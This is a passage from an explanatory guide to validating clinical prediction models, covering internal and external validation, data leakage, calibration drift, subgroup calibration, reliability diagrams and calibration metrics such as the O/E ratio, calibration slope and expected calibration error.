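With ordinary logistic regression, the slope in the bootstrap sample is always 1. If it averages 0.85 in the original patients, the optimism is 0.15 and the corrected slope is 0.85. This estimates how the procedure performs when applied to all 200 patients, without setting any data aside. In the trauma experiment, bootstrapping came closer to the large-sample result than splitting did, and Collins and colleagues recommend it for smaller samples. However, the team must automate every step, including choices it originally made by eye. Because each bootstrap sample includes most of the original patients, a very flexible model that fits them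 almost exactly can still look too good.

*Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* reports that its model had an apparent calibration slope of 1.005, a bootstrap-corrected slope of 0.896, and a slope of 0.846 from leaving out one patient at a time. With the lowest slope and its intercept of 0.061, a predicted risk of 90% should be about 87%.

Internal validation is useful for checking the calibration slope but not the average predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2019 that the average predicted risk will match the event rate in internal validation, because both come from the same population. Checking whether the average is right for patients elsewhere requires data from those patients.

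### Data leakage

Every form of internal validation can fail if information about the test patients reaches the model before the test, a problem called data leakage. It often happens when analysts prepare the whole dataset before splitting it.

Choosing predictors before splitting the data is a serious leak. Suppose a team measures 1,000 blood markers in 200 patients, and none of the markers is related to the outcome. About 50 will be associated with it at the 5% significance level by chance. If the team picks those 50 using all the patients and then cross-validates a model built on them, the model will appear to work, because the same chance associations exist in the patients held out for testing.

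Oversampling before the split puts copies of the same patient in both the training and test sets. If a patient has two records, a 70/30 split separates them 42% of the time. Balancing the classes also raises the event rate among the test patients from 35% to 50%. A model whose predicted risks are much too high for real patients can then have an O/E ratio of 1.

Imputation, or filling in missing values, can also leak information. Replacing a missing blood pressure with the average of all 200 patients leaks very little. More elaborate methods predict the missing value from the patient's other data, and if that data includes the outcome, the filled-in value will contain information about the outcome. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted their imputation models to the training data and then applied them to the test data, which avoided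 leakage between the two sets.

Recalibration must also come before the test. If a team adjusts the predicted risks with a logistic regression fitted to the test patients, the adjusted risks will have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 in those patients, just as in development data. A team can prevent all these leaks by treating each step that learns from data as part of the model and repeating it inside every training set or bootstrap sample.

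### Other hospitals

Even a leak-free internal test cannot show whether a model depends on peculiarities of the place where the data were collected. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a deep learning model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that had an AUC-ROC of 0.78 in a random test set. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on traits such as age, and on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the AUC-ROC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Scanner models and ordering habits may be related to fractures quite differently in another hospital.

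Testing a model in one other hospital also doesn't show how well calibrated it will be elsewhere. A model that predicts death from COVID-19 was tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled O/E ratio was 0.65, but the 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range of ratios in new places, ran from 0.23 to 1.89. The model might predict over four times as many deaths as occur in one hospital and about half as many as occur in another.

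Teams with data from several hospitals or regions can examine this variation while developing a model. In internal-external cross-validation, they leave out one hospital at a time, fit the model to the others and test it on the one left out. They then fit the final model to all the data. Collins and colleagues prefer this to permanently reserving some hospitals for testing.

Results can differ even within one country. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* reports regional tests of this kind in England. When the researchers fitted the model without London and then tested it there, the slope was 0.93 but the intercept was 0.46, so the odds of the outcome were about 58% higher than predicted. In the North East the intercept was 0.00, though with a wide confidence interval.

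### Later years

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, developed seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. Discrimination held steady in all seven, with an AUC-ROC of around 0.75, but calibration worsened because the models overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The overestimation grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the machine learning models.

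Larger shifts have occurred in heart surgery. Researchers tested the EuroSCORE model, which predicts death in the hospital after an operation, on 317,292 operations performed in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients had become older and sicker, which raised their predicted risks, but surgery and the care around it had improved. The AUC-ROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the worsening calibration.

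It matters whether the general level of risk has changed or the effects of individual predictors have. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care in Silesia, Poland, found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed between periods. These changes partly canceled out, so in later patients the model's calibration slope stayed near 1 and mainly its intercept moved. Recalibration can correct this kind of shift fairly easily.

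To test for drift, Collins and colleagues recommend fitting the model to all the available data and testing it on later patients as their outcomes become known. They advise against fitting it to older patients in the development data and testing it on recent ones, because the model then reflects outdated care. Reversing the periods would only show how well the model predicts past outcomes.

### Patient subgroups

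Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, tested two widely used models on the records of a large health insurer. They applied the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict cardiovascular disease, to 1,021,041 people, and FRAX, which predicts fractures caused by osteoporosis, to 1,116,324. They divided both populations into hundreds of subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

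After a local adjustment, both models were almost perfectly calibrated overall, but not in many of the subgroups. An earlier version of the study, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), gives the ratios that compare observed with expected events:

| Model | Whole population | Highest fifth of subgroups | Lowest fifth of subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
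| Pooled Cohort Equations | 1.01 | above 1.49 | below 0.81 |
| FRAX | 0.99 | above 1.25 | below 0.87 |

Chance is unlikely to explain errors this large. Each subgroup had at least 5,000 people, according to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*. With 5,000 people and an event rate of 5%, for example, chance would usually move the ratio by no more than about 12% either way.

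Barda and colleagues then recalibrated the predictions by subgroup, which reduced the variance of these ratios by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX. They checked this on people whose data the recalibration had not used, but who all belonged to the same insurer. Kapash, Barda and colleagues later tested a similar method on populations that differed from the development data (*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, 2025). It reduced the average subgroup error by 71.8%.

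### A diabetes model tested on another survey

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) developed a model that estimates whether a person has diabetes from eight facts that require no blood test, such as age, body mass index and physical activity. They developed it on 15,685 people from NHANES, a US survey that includes physical examinations and laboratory tests, then tested it on an external dataset of 1,285,783 people from BRFSS, a US telephone survey.

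The AUC-ROC fell from 0.794 in cross-validation to 0.717 in BRFSS, and the predicted risks were too high. The tenth of people with the highest predictions all had predicted risks above 50%, but only 40% to 45% of them had diabetes. The model overstated their risk by 10 to 15 percentage points. Its Brier score was 0.123, worse than the score of about 0.115 it would have got by giving everyone a risk of 13.3%, the proportion of the BRFSS sample with diabetes.

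Net benefit was negative at thresholds above 18%, which happens only when the share of selected people who have the condition is smaller than the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, for instance, fewer than 20% of those selected had diabetes, although the model gave each of them a risk of at least 20%. The overestimation therefore extended well beyond the top tenth. At thresholds between 10% and about 18%, using the model was better than screening everyone or no one.

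Pall and colleagues suggest that the model learned associations specific to NHANES. They also used class weights, which inflate predicted risks. At the NHANES diabetes rate of 18.5%, fully balancing the classes would multiply the odds by about 4.4 and turn a risk of 42% into 76%. The reported error is smaller than this, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

The surveys also measured physical activity and diabetes differently. In NHANES 25% of people counted as physically active, compared with 76% in BRFSS, a gap that Pall and colleagues attribute mostly to measurement. More importantly, NHANES counted anyone with a high blood sugar test as having diabetes, while BRFSS counted only people who said a doctor had diagnosed it. Part of the apparent overestimation may therefore come from undiagnosed diabetes that BRFSS could not detect.

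### What counts as an observed event

Lam and colleagues tested a model that estimates whether a person has lost six or more teeth, going in the opposite direction between the same two surveys. They developed it on BRFSS, where people report their own tooth loss. The O/E ratio was 1.01 in other BRFSS respondents from the same year but 1.35 in NHANES, where examiners counted the teeth. Leaving wisdom teeth out of the NHANES count should have made events rarer, so it cannot explain the excess. Differences between the two populations may also have contributed. Before attributing an O/E ratio far from 1 to the model, researchers should check that both datasets define the event in the same way.

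A similar problem arises when patients leave a study before the prediction period ends. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* tested a model of death within 180 days in 123 patients with infected heart valves or heart lining. Forty-one died, and nine were last seen alive before day 180. Counting those nine as survivors gives a death rate of 33.3%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which counts patients only for as long as they are followed, gives 34.7%. The model's average prediction was 27.3%.

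Patients who die of other causes need different treatment from those who leave the study. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients die of colon cancer within five years and 40 die of something else. Of the 50 who remain, 10 die of colon cancer in the next five years, so the ten-year risk of dying of colon cancer is 20%. If an analyst treats the 40 who died of something else as having left the study after five years, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. That would be the risk if nobody died of anything else, and a model that correctly predicted 20% would seem to underestimate the risk. Booth, Mozumder and colleagues (2023), in *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*, instead use the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which accounts for the other deaths and would give 20% here.

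Long prediction periods also make drift harder to avoid, since a model of ten-year risk needs data from patients diagnosed at least ten years ago. Booth and colleagues fitted a standard model to US colon cancer patients diagnosed between 1995 and 2004. The model overestimated the ten-year risk of death from the disease among patients diagnosed in 2005, because survival had improved.

Using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 30%, which is correct if they go untreated. Their doctors see the predictions and prescribe a drug that prevents a third of the events, so 20 patients have the event instead of 30. The O/E ratio is 0.67, and the model appears to overestimate risk because doctors acted on its predictions. If someone then recalibrates it to predict 20%, and doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, the next 100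 such patients will go untreated and 30 of them will have the event.

Researchers need to know who received treatment, and whether the predicted risk is meant to apply with or without it, to interpret such a test. Testing on patients from before the model was introduced avoids the problem, but those records become less representative every year. Testing only on untreated patients does not solve it, because doctors may have left them untreated for good reasons that the model does not take into account.

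## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

With the test patients chosen and their outcomes checked, an analyst can plot observed event rates against predicted risks. This plot is a reliability diagram, which medical papers usually call a calibration plot. The basic version takes six steps:

1. Sort the patients by predicted risk.
2. Divide them into bins, which are groups of patients with similar predicted risks.
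3. Calculate the mean predicted risk and the event rate in each bin.
4. Plot one point per bin, with mean predicted risk on the horizontal axis and event rate on the vertical axis.
5. Draw the diagonal line on which the two are equal.
6. Add a histogram of the predicted risks underneath, to show how many patients lie behind each part of the plot.

Model A, from the constructed example, gives its 200 patients only five different risks, so each risk can have its own bin. The event rate is 10% where the model predicts 5%, and 20% where it predicts 15%. Both points lie above the diagonal because more patients had the event than the model predicted. The third point is on the diagonal at 30%. The last two lie below it, with event rates of 45% and 70% where the model predicts 55% and 85%. Model A's predictions are therefore too extreme at both ends. The histogram has five equal bars because each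 point represents 40 patients.

Some researchers plot each bin at its midpoint instead of its mean predicted risk, which can be very misleading. The Ontario mortality model of Habbous and colleagues predicted a risk below 10% for 98% of its 3.6 million test patients, and 0.5% of those patients died. Plotting that bin at its midpoint of 5% would make the model seem to overestimate their risk tenfold.

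### Choosing the bins

Most models give nearly every patient a different risk, so the analyst has to decide where one bin ends and the next begins. The bins can be equal-width, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%, or equal-size, with the same number of patients in each, such as a tenth of the total.

Equal-width and equal-size bins both work poorly for high risks, which are rare in most clinical data. With equal-width bins, the top bins may hold too few patients for a reliable event rate. In Ontario, only 321 people had a predicted risk of 70% or more. With equal-size bins, the top bin covers too much of the scale. Even if Habbous and colleagues divided their patients into 100 equal-size bins, the top bin would run from a little over 20% to the highest predicted risk.

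Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, show that binning can hide miscalibration at high predicted risks. They tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Nine of the ten equal-size bins had predicted risks below 20%, and the last had a mean of about 40%. The model overestimated risk most at predictions above that, where the binned plot had no points.

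A wide bin can also hide errors that cancel out. If one bin held model A's patients with predicted risks of 15%, 30% and 55%, its mean predicted risk would be 33% and its event rate 32%. Its point would lie almost on the diagonal, although two of the three predicted risks are wrong.

Small changes to the bin edges can also change the diagram. Suppose ten patients have predicted risks of 12%, 14%, 16%, 18%, 19%, 21%, 23%, 24%, 25% and 27%, and only those at 19% and 21% have the event. The table shows the two points that result from dividing the whole scale into 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins.

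| Bins on the scale | Edge between the two groups | Lower group: mean risk, event rate | Upper group: mean risk, event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22.2% | 17%, 33% (2 of 6) | 25%, 0% (0 of 4) |
| 10 | 20% | 16%, 20% (1 of 5) | 24%, 20% (1 of 5) |
| 11 | 18.2% | 15%, 0% (0 of 4) | 23%, 33% (2 of 6) |

The event rate falls with predicted risk in the first row, stays level in the second and rises in the third. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, found the same instability in 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, where 9, 10 and 11 bins gave drastically different diagrams. They note that bins with equal numbers of cases are also often unstable, usually because several cases share the same prediction at a bin's edge. For example, dividing model A's patients into tenths would split each group of 40 in two. The four events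 among the patients at 5% might then be divided evenly between the two halves or all be in one, depending on the order of the rows in the data file.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, derives how the number of equal-size bins should grow with the number of patients. With m bins and n patients, each bin has about n/m patients, so the variance of the event rates is proportional to m/n. The squared error from merging patients with different risks is proportional to 1/m². In large samples, the best balance between the two is to let m grow in proportion to the cube root of n. Using the cube root itself gives 10 bins for 1,000 patients and 100 for a million. Any fixed number of bins generally leaves some error that more patients cannot remove.

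Riley, Archer and colleagues warn that grouping patients "can be gamed", since a researcher can try several numbers of bins and publish the plot that makes the model look best calibrated. They recommend a smoothed curve based on individual patients, with binned points only as an addition.

### Loess and spline curves

Loess (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing) uses a window that slides along the scale instead of fixed bins. To estimate the event rate at a predicted risk of 20%, for example, the software does the following:

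1. It selects a fixed share of the patients, those whose predicted risks are closest to 20%. This share is the span.
2. It gives each of them a weight of (1 − u³)³, where u is the patient's distance from 20% divided by the distance of the farthest patient selected. A patient halfway to the edge of the window gets a weight of 0.67, and one 90% of the way gets 0.02.
3. It fits a straight line or a parabola to their outcomes, coded 0 or 1, using these weights.
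4. It reads off the height of that line at 20%.

Repeating the local fit along the scale produces the curve. A small span makes the curve follow chance variation, and a large one flattens real bends. Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, found that a span of 0.75, the default in R, worked well. In their simulations of models that left out a curved effect, event rates calculated within tenths of the patients varied more than the loess curves.

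Loess assumes only that the event rate changes smoothly, but it is unreliable where there are few patients. Austin and Steyerberg simulated correctly specified models and drew 50 curves for each setting. At event rates of 10% and 50%, the curves nearly coincided where most patients lay but spread apart at the highest predicted risks. At an event rate of 1%, calibration was hard to judge in samples of 500 or 1,000 patients, which contain only about 5 or 10 events.

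The window also has to widen where patients are scarce. If 90% of patients have risks below 20%, a window centered on 80% must include many of them to cover three-quarters of the sample. Loess can also estimate event rates below 0% or above 100%, because it fits straight lines to outcomes coded as 0 or 1. It is slightly inaccurate even when the predictions are perfect. In the simulations in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a loess curve for the true risks did not lie exactly on the diagonal.

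Spline curves keep estimated event rates between 0 and 1 because the analyst fits them with logistic regression, modeling the logit of the event rate as a smooth function of the logit of the predicted risk. A restricted cubic spline builds this function from cubic curves joined at points called knots, with straight lines beyond the outermost knots. More knots allow more bends. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) uses four knots at the statistician Frank Harrell's default positions, the 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th percentiles of predicted risk. It also tests a penalized spline, which limits bending by an amount estimated from the data.

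Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, use the data to choose the amount of smoothing for both methods. For splines, they choose between three, four and five knots with a statistical test of whether the extra knots improve the fit. For loess, they choose the span with the best score on a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes complexity.

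A restricted cubic spline assumes that the curve is straight at both ends, which is a strong assumption when high risks are rare. In the Ontario data, the 95th percentile of predicted risk lies between 3% and 5%. With Harrell's default knots, the curve would be a straight line on the logit scale above that percentile, so it could not show a bend at 50%, even though it would look precise.

A spline with no bends is a logistic regression on the logit of the predicted risk, so it shows only the calibration intercept and slope. In the earlier example of weak calibration, it would lie on the diagonal even though the event rate was 15% among patients with a predicted risk of 25%.

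Even a curve close to the diagonal shows only moderate calibration, because it averages over patients with the same predicted risk. Austin and Steyerberg simulated models that left out a yes/no predictor and its interaction with another predictor. On average, the loess curves showed no miscalibration in any of four scenarios, although in one the omission cut the AUC-ROC from 0.80 to 0.69.

When some patients leave a study early, the standard curves need adjusting. *Locally Estimated Scatterplot Smoothing for Censored Survival Data* adjusts loess curves by giving extra weight to patients with known outcomes, so that they also represent those who left.

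### Isotonic regression and CORP diagrams

Isotonic regression needs no span or knots. It assumes that the event rate never falls as the predicted risk rises, and it finds the curve of this kind that fits the outcomes best. The usual method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the patients and make a block for each distinct predicted risk, with its own event rate.
2. Look for two neighboring blocks in which the one with higher predicted risks has the lower event rate. Merge them and calculate their joint event rate.
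3. Repeat until the event rate no longer falls anywhere.

The first four of the ten patients in the binning example had no event, so they stay at 0%. The patient at 21% had the event and the next one, at 23%, did not, so they merge into a block with a rate of 50%. The patient at 19% had the event, which gives a rate of 100%. This is higher than the block's rate, so the patient joins the block and raises its rate to 67%. The patients at 24%, 25% and 27% had no event and join one after another, lowering the rate to 50%, 40% and then 33%. The finished curve is 0% up to a predicted risk of 18% and 33% from 19% upward. This is the same grouping as with 11 bins, but the algorithm finds it without preset bin edges. Model A's event rates already rise from group to group, so the algorithm would leave its five points unchanged.

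Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan call a diagram drawn this way a CORP diagram, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin, and its height is the event rate of the cases in it. In one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, those from 17% to 38% formed one bin, in which it rained 12.5% of the time. Those from 40% to 81% formed another, in which it rained 48% of the time. In simulations in the 2020 version of their paper, CORP estimates had a smaller mean squared error than binned estimates at every sample size. The simulated forecasts were calibrated, so the true event rate always rose with the forecast, as the method assumes.

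The curve is least reliable at the ends of the scale. If every patient has a different predicted risk, it starts at 0% whenever the lowest-risk patient has no event, and ends at 100% whenever the highest-risk patient has one. A few patients can produce either result by chance.

Isotonic regression assumes that the event rate never falls as predicted risk rises, but this assumption can fail. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) tested three models of low birth weight on one million US births. One model treated each extra week of pregnancy as having the same effect, and its event rate did not rise steadily for predicted risks between 0.1% and 2.7%. Isotonic regression turns such a dip into a flat stretch. A flat stretch also appears when a model does not separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, so analysts should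 compare any long flat stretch with a loess or spline curve.

### Confidence bands and consistency bands

Every reliability diagram varies by chance, and analysts show this with two kinds of band. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows which true event rates are compatible with the data. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows where the curve would usually fall if the model were calibrated. Binned points can have both kinds of interval, as the table shows for model A.

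| Predicted risk | Event rate (40 patients) | 95% confidence interval | 95% consistency range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4% to 23% | 0% to 12.5% |
| 15% | 20% | 10% to 35% | 5% to 27.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% to 45% | 17.5% to 45% |
| 55% | 45% | 31% to 60% | 40% to 70% |
| 85% | 70% | 55% to 82% | 72.5% to 95% |

Only the last row is clearly inconsistent with calibration. If 40 patients each had a true risk of 85%, the number of events would nearly always be between 29 and 38, but here it was 28. The other gaps could be due to chance, including the one of 10 percentage points at 55%. Even the last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least one of the five points would fall outside its consistency range in about 13% of samples even if all of model A's risks were correct.

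To calculate a confidence band for a loess or spline curve, an analyst can refit the curve in about 1,000 bootstrap samples. At each predicted risk, the band runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the refitted curves. For a consistency band, the analyst keeps the predicted risks but simulates new outcomes, so that a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a 20% chance of the event in each simulation. The analyst refits the curve to each simulated dataset and takes the same percentiles.

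A curve that leaves the consistency band is evidence of miscalibration, but a model whose curve stays inside may still be miscalibrated, because the band is wide when there are few patients. A confidence band is better for judging how large the error might be. Riley, Archer and colleagues tested a model of breast cancer recurrence on 686 patients. At a predicted risk of 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the event rate ran from 78% to 100%, so the prediction might be almost right or far too low.

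Confidence bands for isotonic curves need more care. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan construct them by simulating outcomes from the fitted curve, and the bands had roughly the right coverage in their simulations with calibrated forecasts. But Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues point out that resampling is not guaranteed in theory to give correct bands for isotonic regression, even with unlimited data.

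All these bands are pointwise, so the 95% applies to each predicted risk separately. The 2022 paper offers a band that contains the entire true curve with at least 95% confidence, assuming that event rates never fall as predicted risk rises. Under that assumption, the true rate at the lowest predicted risk in any run of neighboring patients is no higher than the run's average. An upper confidence limit for the run's event rate is therefore also an upper limit for everyone with a predicted risk at or below the lowest in the run. The same reasoning gives lower limits for everyone at or above the highest. The method calculates strict limits for every possible run and keeps the tightest.

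The band is narrow enough to be useful only with about 5,000 patients or more. With the million births, the best model's band contained the whole diagonal. At a predicted risk of 5%, the band for the true rate ran from 4.6% to 6.7%.

Standard bands also treat patients as independent, although patients from the same hospital tend to be similar. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues studied the ovarian tumor model ADNEX in 2,489 women from 17 hospitals, where the share of malignant tumors ranged from 16% to 72%. One of their methods fits a curve for each hospital and averages the curves at each of 100 predicted risks. It then adds a prediction band that estimates where the curve for a new hospital would lie.

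### Reading the shape

The table gives the event rates that four common kinds of error would produce at three predicted risks.

| Error | Predicted 10% | Predicted 50% | Predicted 90% | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds four times too high | 3% | 20% | 69% | Below the diagonal |
| Odds four times too low | 31% | 80% | 97% | Above the diagonal |
| Risks too extreme (slope 0.5) | 25% | 50% | 75% | Above at low risks, below at high risks |
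| Risks too modest (slope 2) | 1% | 50% | 99% | Below at low risks, above at high risks |

Uniform over- or underestimation bows the curve instead of shifting it parallel to the diagonal, because event rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The models fitted to balanced data earlier, whose predicted odds were about four times too high, should have a curve like the one in the first row. The breast cancer model underestimated risk, with a curve mostly above the diagonal and an O/E ratio of 1.27.

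When risks are too extreme or too modest, the curve crosses the diagonal, though not necessarily at 50%. Model A's curve, for example, crosses at 30%. *Probability Calibration curves*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows both shapes on artificial data. A naive Bayes model, which treats its predictors as independent, gives risks that are too extreme because ten of its 20 predictors repeat information from others. A linear support vector classifier, whose scores the example simply rescales to run from 0 to 1, gives risks that are too modest.

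Other models are wrong only in part of the range. The heart attack model was well calibrated up to about 15% but overestimated risks above 20%. Its calibration slope of 0.72 suggests that its predicted risks are generally too extreme, and the plot shows where. Riley, Archer and colleagues argue that the model could still be useful because doctors are more likely to base decisions on risks of 5% to 10%, and a patient with a predicted risk above 30% is at high risk even if the true figure is somewhat lower.

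Before interpreting a bend in the curve, the reader should check the histogram to see how many patients have predicted risks in that range. Of the 321 people in Ontario with predicted risks of 70% or more, 69% died, which looks like overestimation. The 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 74%, so the error could be small. Riley, Archer and colleagues advise making the plot square, with the same scale on both axes, because stretching one axis can hide miscalibration. If most predicted risks are low, a second square panel can enlarge the low-risk corner, as Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues did for risks below 10%.

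### Plots of confidence against accuracy

Many machine learning papers use "reliability diagram" for a different plot. Their models choose among several classes, such as ten skin conditions. The horizontal axis shows confidence, the probability the model gives to the most likely class, and the vertical axis shows accuracy, the share of cases in which that class was correct. *Bayesian continual learning via spiking neural networks* defines its diagrams this way.

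A plot of accuracy against confidence can look perfect even when the predicted risks of a particular outcome are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of cancer and another 100 an 80% risk, but 30 of the first group and 90 of the second have cancer. The model underestimates the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups. Its confidence is 80% for all 200 patients, because a 20% risk of cancer means an 80% probability of no cancer. It correctly classifies 70 patients in the first group and 90 in the second, so its accuracy is also 80% and the point lies on the diagonal.

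With more than two classes, the plot may also leave out the risk that matters most. A 15% probability of melanoma could justify a biopsy, but it would not appear in the plot if the model gave a harmless mole a higher probability. To check melanoma risks, an analyst should plot every patient's predicted probability of melanoma against the share of patients with similar predictions who had it.

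## Measuring calibration error

A reliability diagram shows where a model's predicted risks are wrong. To compare models or hospitals, researchers also summarize the diagram with single numbers, but each of these numbers can look good for a poor model. Two more models for the 200 constructed patients illustrate this. Model D ranks the five groups in the same order as model A, but its errors switch between overestimates and underestimates twice. Model E gives every patient a risk of 35%, the overall event rate.

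| Group (40 patients each) | Events | Event rate | Model A | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| 2 | 8 | 20% | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 12 | 30% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 | 18 | 45% | 55% | 50% | 35% |
| 5 | 28 | 70% | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Total events | 70 | 35% | 76 expected | 70 expected | 70 expected |

In the formulas, N is the number of patients, y is a patient's outcome (1 or 0), p is the predicted risk, L is the logit of p, and ȳ is the overall event rate.

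### The average risk

The O/E ratio divides the observed events by the expected ones:

O/E = Σy / Σp

For model A, the ratio of observed to expected events is 70/76, or 0.92, so 8% fewer patients had the event than the model predicted. A ratio below 1 means the predicted risks are too high on average, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low.

Papers don't always follow this convention. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020) uses the inverse ratio, E/O, which is 1.09 for model A. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* defines the ratio as observed over expected but describes values above 1 as overprediction, which is true only of E/O. Other papers report the difference between the average observed and predicted risks, which are 35% and 38% for model A, but they don't all subtract in the same order. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson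 and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, subtract the predicted risk from the outcome, which gives −0.03. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, subtracts the outcome from the predicted risk, which gives +0.03.

The calibration intercept measures the same error on the logit scale. The analyst fits a logistic regression in which the slope stays fixed at 1:

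logit(probability of the event) = a + L

Adding the fitted a to every patient's logit makes the expected number of events equal the observed number. For model A, a is −0.20. This changes the five risks to about 4%, 13%, 26%, 50% and 82%, giving 70 expected events. Since e to the power −0.20 is 0.82, the correction lowers every patient's odds by 18%.

The intercept is 0 exactly when the O/E ratio is 1, but an error can look much larger on one measure than on the other. When events are rare, the intercept is close to the natural logarithm of O/E. When they are common, it can be much larger, because raising the odds has little effect on risks that are already near 100%. Van Calster and colleagues found an intercept of 0.81 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model with an O/E ratio of 1.23, although the logarithm of 1.23 is only 0.21. An intercept of 0.81 means that every woman's predicted odds of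 cancer had to be multiplied by about 2.2 to raise the expected number of cancers by 23%. Van Calster and colleagues consider the O/E ratio more intuitive than the intercept.

Neither measure can detect errors that cancel out. Model D has an O/E ratio of 1 and an intercept of 0, even though its predicted risk is wrong in every group.

### The slope and the second intercept

To find the calibration slope, the analyst lets the regression estimate both numbers:

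logit(probability of the event) = a + b × L

For model A the slope b is about 0.65 and the intercept a is about −0.30. The fitted event rates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 46% and 70%, so this line describes model A's errors almost perfectly. The slope is below 1 because model A's risks are too extreme. (A supplementary table in Van Calster and colleagues' guidance links slopes below 1 to risks that are too modest, but the main text has it right.)

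Model A has two intercepts, −0.20 and −0.30, which measure different things. The first is the correction that makes the average predicted risk right when the slope is fixed at 1. The second is the height of the fitted line where L is 0, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 50%. An intercept of −0.30 means that the fitted event rate at that point is about 43%, even if no patient has a predicted risk near 50%.

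The intercept with the slope fixed at 1 and the intercept from the joint fit can even have opposite signs. Model C, with risks of 1%, 2%, 4%, 51% and 99%, has 62.8 expected events and an O/E ratio of 1.11, so its risks are too low on average. With the slope fixed at 1, its intercept is +0.53, which correctly reflects this underestimation. In the joint fit, the slope is 0.28 and the intercept is −0.31. Anyone who used −0.31 to judge the average risk would wrongly conclude that model C overestimates it.

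Researchers confuse the two intercepts partly because both are called the "calibration intercept". Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)*, describe an intercept and slope from a regression of the outcome on the logit, and say that they show whether the average predicted risk is right and whether the risks vary too much or too little. But the intercept shows whether the average is right only if it is fitted with the slope fixed at 1. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, define weak calibration as an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 in the joint fit, while Van Calster and colleagues combine the slope with the intercept from the fixed-slope fit. These definitions are equivalent because the two intercepts are equal when the slope is 1. Confusing the intercepts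 matters when the slope is far from 1. Habbous and colleagues avoided this in their Ontario mortality study by comparing the average predicted risk with the event rate separately from the joint fit.

A straight line fitted on the logit scale cannot show curvature in a model's calibration. Model D has a calibration slope of 1.00 (0.997 before rounding), and both its intercepts round to 0.00, but its predicted risks are too low in groups 1 and 5 and too high in groups 2 to 4. These errors cancel in the fitted line, as in the earlier example of weak calibration.

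The same thing happened with the liver failure model, whose predicted risks departed from a smoothed curve even though its slope was exactly 1 and its intercept exactly 0 in both hospitals. Deng and colleagues report a largest gap of 12.8 percentage points in the development data and 11.3 in the second hospital. The second hospital had only 46 patients, so chance could explain much of its gap.

### Average and maximum gaps

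The expected calibration error, or ECE, uses the bins of a reliability diagram. It averages the distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of patients n in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |mean predicted risk − event rate|

With one bin per group, model A's gaps are 5, 5, 0, 10 and 15 percentage points. Each group has a fifth of the patients, so the ECE is the mean gap, 0.07. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.15. Model D has the same maximum calibration error but an ECE of 0.08, so it is slightly worse than model A by ECE, although its O/E ratio and slope look perfect.

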